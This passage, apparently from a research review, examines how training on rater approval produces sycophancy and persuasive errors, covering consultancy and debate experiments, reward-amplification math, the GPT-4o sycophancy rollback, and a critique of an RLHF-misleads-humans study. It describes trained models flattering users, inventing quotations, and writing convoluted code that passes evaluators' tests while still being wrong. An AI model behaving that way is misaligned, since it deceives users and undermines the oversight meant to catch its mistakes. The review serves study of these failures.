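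Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, GPT-4o's did not change significantly, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They tried consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy dropped from 84.38% to 76.56%. Debate lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, though that drop was not quite significant. The consultancy result is a bad sign for RLAIF, because a fairly capable model was right more often before a stronger model explained the matter to it.

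### Is consultancy too weak a baseline?

Most of these experiments aim to show that debate helps, and critics have objected that consultancy is too easy to beat. The experimenters make the consultant defend a false answer half the time, then count the resulting errors against consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede this in the published version of their study and call consultancy a weak baseline because of the 50/50 assignment. They say it would be stronger evidence for debate if it clearly outperformed the judge answering alone.

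The objection is correct about overall accuracy. Judges at New York University accepted about 88% of true answers and 40% of false ones from human consultants. At the same rates, with a policy that is right 90 times out of 100, they would accept 79 of the 90 right answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Their accuracy would be 85%, compared with 74% when half the answers are right, but they would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

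For predictions about RLHF, though, the coin flip is useful. By the formula above, doubling the accuracy under a 50/50 split and subtracting 100% gives a_T − a_F, which is how much more often judges approve an answer when it is true than when it is false.

| Study | Judges | Expert | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | a_T − a_F in consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 48 points |
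| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 60 points |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 56 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 8 points |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.75% | −2.5 points |

The last column assumes that exactly half the consultants had the true answer, so it is approximate where the experimenters assigned sides at random. The value in the bottom row is effectively zero. The rows differ in more than their judges, and the most important difference is probably that the consultants in the first four rows could quote from a text that settled the question.

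Open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, addresses the objection more directly. Elasky and colleagues call it a "cleaner baseline" for this reason. Roger estimated a 70% chance that it would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the story questions if researchers trained the consultant with reinforcement learning.

Nobody in these experiments did that training, but Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy with the sessions in which the consultant happened to be defending its own answer. They did the same for debate, treating the debater who was defending the model's own answer as the one who had chosen. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with the open consultant than with the open debate. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and the weaker judges did better with the consultant. Once the consultant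 picks its own answer, then, debate no longer wins on accuracy. (An early version of these results understated the case for open consultancy. Roger's comments prompted a search for bugs, and in July 2024 Kenton and colleagues published revised figures, mainly raising its accuracy.)

Open consultancy did so well because the consultant was usually right and its judges usually agreed with it. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges rejected more of the right choices but caught far more of the wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues conclude that using a weak judge's approval of a consultant as a training signal risks amplifying the consultant's mistakes.

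That conclusion needs a qualification. Training depends on whether a true answer earns more approval than a false answer to the same question, but the finding compares the consultant's right and wrong choices, which come from different questions. Kenton and colleagues ran both sides of every question, so their transcripts could be used to make the same-question comparison. The finding does show that the judge's approval does not help identify which of the consultant's chosen answers are wrong.

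Their consultants also differ from a trained policy, because each argued for the answer it would have given anyway, while a policy trained for approval would shift towards whichever answer is easiest to defend. When that answer is false, the consultant learns to choose it every time. As Khan points out, ordinary consultancy is then safer, because a coin flip assigns the consultant the true answer half the time. Open consultancy therefore answers the objection about accuracy, but doesn't settle which answers a trained consultant would choose.

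In a reply to Roger, a researcher from the New York team worried that judges in the open version may stop paying attention and defer to the model once it is reliable enough. The suggested remedy is to concentrate supervision on cases where the model errs, which would push the odds that it is right back towards 50/50.

### What this predicts for a trained policy

What follows is an inference, because none of the researchers above trained a consultant on judges' approval, as Arnesen and colleagues did.

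If raters behave like these judges, they will accept a substantial share of a policy's wrong answers, particularly when the policy can leave out contrary evidence and the raters do not know what to ask for. Training for approval should raise that share, because it selects for whatever persuades the rater, much as best-of-N sampling did, and the share should keep rising as the policy gets more persuasive. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence that raters will accept wrong answers. It comes from questions about one collection of stories, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the trend holds for consultants on their wider range of tasks.

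A higher false positive rate need not lead users to believe more falsehoods if the policy also becomes more accurate. Suppose a policy is right 90 times out of 100 and raters accept 13% of its errors, as judges did with GPT-4. Raters would then accept about 1.3 wrong answers per hundred. If training raises the false positive rate to 40%, the figure for human consultants, they would accept 4 if the policy's accuracy stays the same, but only 1.2 if it rises to 97%. In the second case, raters would see fewer errors and catch a smaller share of them, so their approval would be weaker evidence that any particular answer was true.

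## How a rater's liking for agreement becomes sycophancy

A consultant argues for its assigned answer whatever the judge thinks, while a sycophantic assistant shifts its answer towards what the user already thinks. A judge who accepts a consultant's false answer has usually changed their mind, but a user who gets a sycophantic answer keeps their original view, perhaps with a little more confidence.

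Most consultancy experiments don't predict sycophancy, and could hardly have produced any. The judges couldn't read the story they were asked about and began near 50% confidence in either answer, so they had no opinion for the consultant to agree with. The consultant also couldn't choose which answer to defend. Agreeing becomes a good strategy only if the judge already leans toward one answer and the consultant can see this and act on it. Open consultancy lets the consultant choose its answer. The experiment on COVID-19 claims suggests that agreeing would then help it persuade the judge, because judges in that experiment often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them.

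### When the policy can see what the rater believes

Suppose 70% of raters hold the true view on some question, 30% hold a false one, and every rater gives 1 point more to a response that matches their own view. A policy that cannot tell the raters apart gains an average of 0.7 points from the true answer and 0.3 from the false one, so training teaches it to give everyone the true answer. If the prompt reveals the rater's view, the policy gains the full point every time by agreeing, so training teaches it to give the false answer to the 30% who already believe it.

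If the proportions were reversed, a policy that could not see the rater's view would learn to repeat a popular misconception to everyone. That is also bad, but it isn't sycophancy, because the answer does not depend on who is asking.

Users often reveal their views in their prompts ("I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure"). But in RLHF, the rater may not be the person who wrote the prompt. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts, as were Meta's annotators for Llama 2. A contractor who rates somebody else's conversation may not share the belief expressed in it.

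Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a rater might favour agreement anyway, because it seems kinder or more supportive. A rater might also share the user's misconception and pick the response that looks right to them. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture and do not test it.

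Finished assistants do respond to information about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a model, each in the voice of a particular invented person. They counted "inappropriate agreement", the model's failure to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

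The test used synthetic profiles and people, and it doesn't show which stage of training taught the models to do this. It does suggest that deployed assistants with a memory of their users are advocates who can read their audience, the condition missing from the story experiments.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. They start from the ideal policy, which reweights the starting model's responses by e^(r/β). Write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means heavier optimisation. Let g(x, y) be any feature of a response, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the trained policy is then

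E_π*[g] = E_ref[g · e^(kr)] / Z, with Z = E_ref[e^(kr)]

where E_ref is an average over the starting model's responses to the prompt. Subtracting the starting average, E_ref[g], gives

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g · e^(kr)] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[e^(kr)]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, e^(kr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when its covariance with e^(kr) is positive, meaning that the behaviour tends to come with higher values of e^(kr) among the responses the starting model would write. The derivation applies to long answers or answers with citations as well as to agreement, regardless of why the reward favours them.

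For a yes-or-no behaviour, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(kr) among those responses and m₀ its average among the rest. The formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

which amounts to multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with a false belief, and each earns 1 more unit of reward than the responses that correct it. At k = 1, the share of agreeing responses becomes 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or 54%. At k = 2, it becomes 76%. If only 1% of responses agree initially, the same reward difference at k = 1 raises the share to 2.7%.

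The starting model therefore matters as much as the reward does. If it almost never agrees with falsehoods, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. As Shapira and colleagues put it, optimisation can amplify such biases but does not create them. This is strictly true of the ideal solution, because reweighting cannot produce a response that the starting model would never write.

When optimisation is weak, a simpler test is enough. For small k, e^(kr) is roughly 1 + kr, so the change is roughly k times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. Sycophancy then rises if agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

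Under heavier optimisation the averages can mislead, because e^(kr) gives enormous weight to the few highest-scoring responses. Take a case where every correction earns 1, while an agreeing response usually earns 0 but one time in ten is so appealing that it earns 5. Corrections earn twice as much on average (1 against 0.5). Yet at k = 1 the share of agreeing responses rises from 30% to 71%, because the policy learns to write the rare appealing kind. Swap the roles, so that one correction in ten is outstanding, and the share falls from 30% to 7%, even though agreement now has the higher average. (Shapira and colleagues give an example of this second sort.)

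Best-of-N sampling works the same way, except that it depends on how responses rank rather than on how far apart their scores are. The change in the share of agreeing responses is N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. If every agreeing response outscored every correction, even slightly, the chosen response would agree unless all N samples were corrections. If 30% of the starting model's responses agree, four samples would raise the share to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If 1% agree, four samples would raise it to about 4%, and sixteen to about 15%.

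### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters by looking only at comparisons between a response that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response in each pair, then average over pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. Raters who choose agreement 73% of the time in every such pair produce a gap of 1, as in the worked example. If they choose it half the time, the gap is zero, so there is no preference for agreement to amplify.

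This bias doesn't have to favour either side of a debate. Raters could reward agreement with users who think a vaccine is dangerous and also with users who exaggerate its benefits. A dataset with equal numbers of both would look balanced, but the reward model could still learn to reward agreement.

Counting how often agreement wins isn't enough to find the bias. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the mean reward gap slightly favours correction. Real choices also won't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the best-fitting reward model can favour correction even when the average log-odds favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four responses where this happens, and prove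 that it cannot happen when the bias is large compared with the model's errors.

They also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting level is

λ = max(0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 1, which exactly cancels the extra reward and leaves the share at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that agree no more than the starting model.

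The method requires someone to know which beliefs are false. A developer can label a set of known misconceptions and hope that the training generalizes to others, but the method can't be applied directly to questions the raters couldn't judge. It also needs a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to endorse a belief in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal from the reward in best-of-N sampling.

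Their experiments test the step from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an objection to the model's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

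So on most prompts these reward models favoured correction. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how big the gaps are and how often the starting model agrees on each kind of prompt. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The arithmetic nearly guarantees that result, but it could have failed because they had measured the gaps on a different model's responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model. These results don't test the step from raters to the reward, which needs evidence about what raters choose.

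### Whether raters prefer agreement

The case against raters goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to praise a text more if the user claimed to like it, and to give up correct answers when the user mildly questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

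Since all five had learned from human feedback, Sharma and colleagues looked at the feedback itself. They sampled 15,000 comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers from the HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors.

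The effect was small, however. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When a user holds a false belief, those two preferences conflict. If raters preferred agreement 56% of the time and nothing offset this, the reward gap would be 0.24. Starting from 30%, that gap would raise the share of agreeing responses to 35% at k = 1 but to 83% at k = 10, so the effect of a slight bias among raters depends on how hard the developer optimises.

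Sharma and colleagues found that optimising responses against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased praise and the repetition of users' mistakes both became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, which, as they note, suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) also contribute.

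In another test, crowdworkers read a message stating a misconception and chose between a persuasive response that agreed and one that explained the error. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test mainly measured whether they could spot a convincing error, rather than whether they liked agreement, because they hadn't stated the belief themselves and couldn't look anything up. If the author-coupling conjecture is right, people who held the misconceptions would have chosen agreement more often.

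Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the search for a preference with a finer measure, grading responses in three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model did the grading and matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of a test sample.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
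| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' responses. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to cover diverse values. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

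Raters' preference for agreement is partly reasonable, because a rater who prefers agreement with a correct statement is doing the job well. When users made valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate.

That conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well than the other datasets. When its users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points, larger than for valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Author coupling would predict this difference, since Chatbot Arena's voters are real users choosing for themselves. But the datasets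 also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so this is only weak evidence for author coupling.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a preference for agreeing with valid claims could lead to sycophancy, because a reward model trained on such data may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. They examined only the raters' choices and did not train a model on them, so they can't say how often this happens.

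They trained models with a language model as the rater. From a large list of values, they picked 20 because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one scoring rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite, following instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric.

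For all 20 values that the researchers had picked to produce a large difference, the model trained on the emphasising rubric agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 values picked at random, it agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others. This is the most direct evidence here that a rater's liking for agreement becomes a policy's behaviour, since the paired runs differed only in what the rater rewarded. But the effect was modest even for the selected values, at about 40% against 37%.

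### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT's model GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to the company, the update not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

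OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post in May, it listed several changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, adjustments to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of a "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check.

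This episode involves two different kinds of human feedback, so it does not prove that human feedback in general causes sycophancy. A ChatGPT user who rates a response wrote the prompt, often holds the belief in question, and has no instructions to put accuracy first. A paid rater usually has guidelines to follow and may be reading a stranger's conversation. OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings. It did not say what the primary signal consisted of, so paid raters' judgements may have helped restrain the model.

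Adding users' ratings to the reward can increase sycophancy because the primary signal then counts for less, even if it is just as accurate as before. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 2 points above corrections. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, correction still leads by 0.4, and at k = 1 training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 22%. If they make up half, agreement leads by 0.5 and the share rises to 41% instead. Agreement earns more than correction once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total.

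OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. But these trials relied on the same kind of approval that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' response.

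This case is evidence for the mechanism from a real product rather than a small experiment, and the behaviour moved in the predicted direction. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no results from retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. The other changes may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where users' stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

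### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when a model first trains on them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objects. The Perez test measures agreement with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar habits in personal advice.

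| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
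| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was close to zero. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any comparisons.

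The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50% on the Perez test, so preference training took Tülu 3 from 35 points above neutral to 42, and supervised fine-tuning had produced 83% of the excess rather than 92%. Even so, the table doesn't fit well with the idea that most sycophancy comes from preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase came even later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when its score on the Perez test rose by nearly 12 points.

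The table doesn't show that human raters bear no responsibility, because they had little to do with these models' preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe how developers made the data for two of the models. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the "preferred" response was simply the one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one came from a much smaller model in the same family. For most of the rest, and for Tülu 3, a GPT model judged responses from a pool of models. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading models that had themselves been through preference training. Raters' preferences could have entered that way, but nobody outside the companies that made those leading models can check.

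Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Tülu 3 the rate fell slightly at the same stage.

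OLMo 3 became more sycophantic, but a preference for agreement in the comparisons doesn't explain the increase. The preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often. When only one response endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time, so by that measure the comparisons discouraged sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. DPO trains a policy to be more like the first model and less like the second, and the policy apparently picked up this difference even from responses on unrelated subjects. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the trained policy gave in only 0.6% of the time.

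This undermines the step from raters' preferences to the reward, but not the covariance formula, which applies to any reward, however it came about. Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model learns from comparisons of agreeing and correcting responses, but OLMo 3's data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed an answer. The policy had to generalise from other comparisons, and it learned behaviour from them that no rater had asked for.

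Studies disagree partly about what to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families and separated two behaviours: deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and giving up an answer after the user objects.

When a question included a claim, they measured how far the claim moved the model and how firmly the model had held its answer beforehand. If the correct answer leads by 1 on a log-odds scale and the user's claim shifts the model by 2 toward a wrong answer, the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim still shifts it by 2. Counting changed answers would make the later model look less sycophantic when it is only more confident.

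On this measure, base models already deferred to claims, and gave a professor's claims more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly widened these differences. In conversation, however, the base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, while every model with further training gave way more often than its base. This tendency also began with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

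Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added suggested answers and other misleading cues to questions. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as the further-trained version, but in the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched more often. They counted only switched answers, so they could have missed the smaller shifts that Yao and colleagues measured. They also compared only base and finished models, so "alignment tuning" in their results covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

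These findings don't contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, but they limit how much of today's sycophancy anyone can blame on raters. The rubric experiment showed that a reward favouring agreement makes a policy more agreeable, and the GPT-4o episode suggests the same. But in the open models, much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and what preference training added did not always come from a liking for agreement. The companies with the most human ratings haven't published the same stage-by-stage measurements of their models. None of these studies trained one policy on human comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the bias towards agreement removed, which would show how much of the sycophancy the raters caused.

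## Whether training on approval produces convincing errors

Unlike sycophancy, convincing errors don't depend on the rater having an opinion. If training on approval makes them more common, the false positive rate should rise during RLHF, even when the policy gets no better at the task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) measured this rate with human evaluators before and after training, making it the closest test of the consultancy prediction. Another group has since found serious problems in its training code.

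### The original result

A policy that fools only the reward model does limited harm, because people who read its responses will notice that something is wrong. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training a policy to score well with a stand-in for human judgement also makes it better at fooling actual people, who take no part in the training.

One task was QuALITY, with the options again reduced to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, which chose an option and argued for it, was a version of Llama 2 7B first trained to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the New York University experiment. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

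For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people judging single arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that of the full set of tests (0.49).

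The evaluators for QuALITY were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For APPS, ten computing students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. No evaluator knew whether a response came from the policy before or after training. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidate evaluators who blindly agreed with the model in practice sessions.

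| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three rows. Among questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last.

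Because correctness stayed roughly constant, the first two columns of figures also show which responses received the extra approval. Accepting more responses raises approval, but it raises the error rate if those responses are wrong and lowers it if they are right. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so almost all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first row, the error rate rose much more than approval did, so evaluators also became less willing to accept right answers. By the end, they misjudged more than half of the answers.

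Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard, either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward and had people evaluate a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

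### How the trained policies misled people

The evaluators had to explain their verdicts, and their comments suggest why they were wrong more often. On QuALITY, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but before training its inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The trained policy also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. It was less likely to switch from defending one option to defending the other, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

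In programming, the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests instead. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted only the trained policy's program. The trained policy had also learned to avoid the kind of mistake that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

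The policy had not been told to mislead anyone, which may make its errors harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on their policy's wrong programs, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it on cue.

### What the reward model and the policy could not see

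Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They first reran the QuALITY training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As before, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of their trained policy's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's group had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

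The training code offered an explanation. It cut each story to a few hundred tokens, when the average story has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues' longer write-up on the forum LessWrong reports how they checked what was lost. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. It usually did not: 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples lacked the necessary information. (GPT-4o is a fallible checker, but with the full story it picked the right answer more than 90% of the time.)

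The reward model had even less information, because it saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper doesn't mention this. An appendix does list the inputs of the reward model trained on verdicts, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily overlook this.

So the policy had to guess on most questions, and the reward model couldn't reliably distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. Making the argument sound better was the obvious way to get more reward. But accuracy improved in the run that rewarded correctness, so if that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn the task at least partly.

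Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering, where the original policy had answered first and then justified its answer. The new prompts followed those of Khan and colleagues, including labels that show whether each quotation appears in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions.

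Since this rerun changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues did another with the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking disappeared even with the restrictions in place. This contradicts the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it. They didn't test which of the two mattered, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days.

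Their definition of reward hacking is also a problem, because it requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. A policy that lacks the information to answer a two-option question will be right about half the time whatever it writes, so its accuracy has little room to fall. It could become far more persuasive without meeting the definition. Wen's main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, which doesn't meet the definition either. Someone would have to show people the responses from the restricted rerun to find out whether this happened again.

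Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also didn't rerun training on the programming task or with the reward model based on verdicts, which was missing the story too. They found milder faults in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write dense code that is hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

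The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence. It is also limited, because the reward came from a fixed rule and not directly from a person's approval. It shows what happens when a policy trains against a rater who runs only a couple of easy checks.

Even if the critique is right, the trained policies did persuade more people to accept wrong responses on both tasks, including readers who had the story in front of them. But the critique casts doubt on whether a developer following normal practice would end up with policies like these.

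### Was the missing story a bug?

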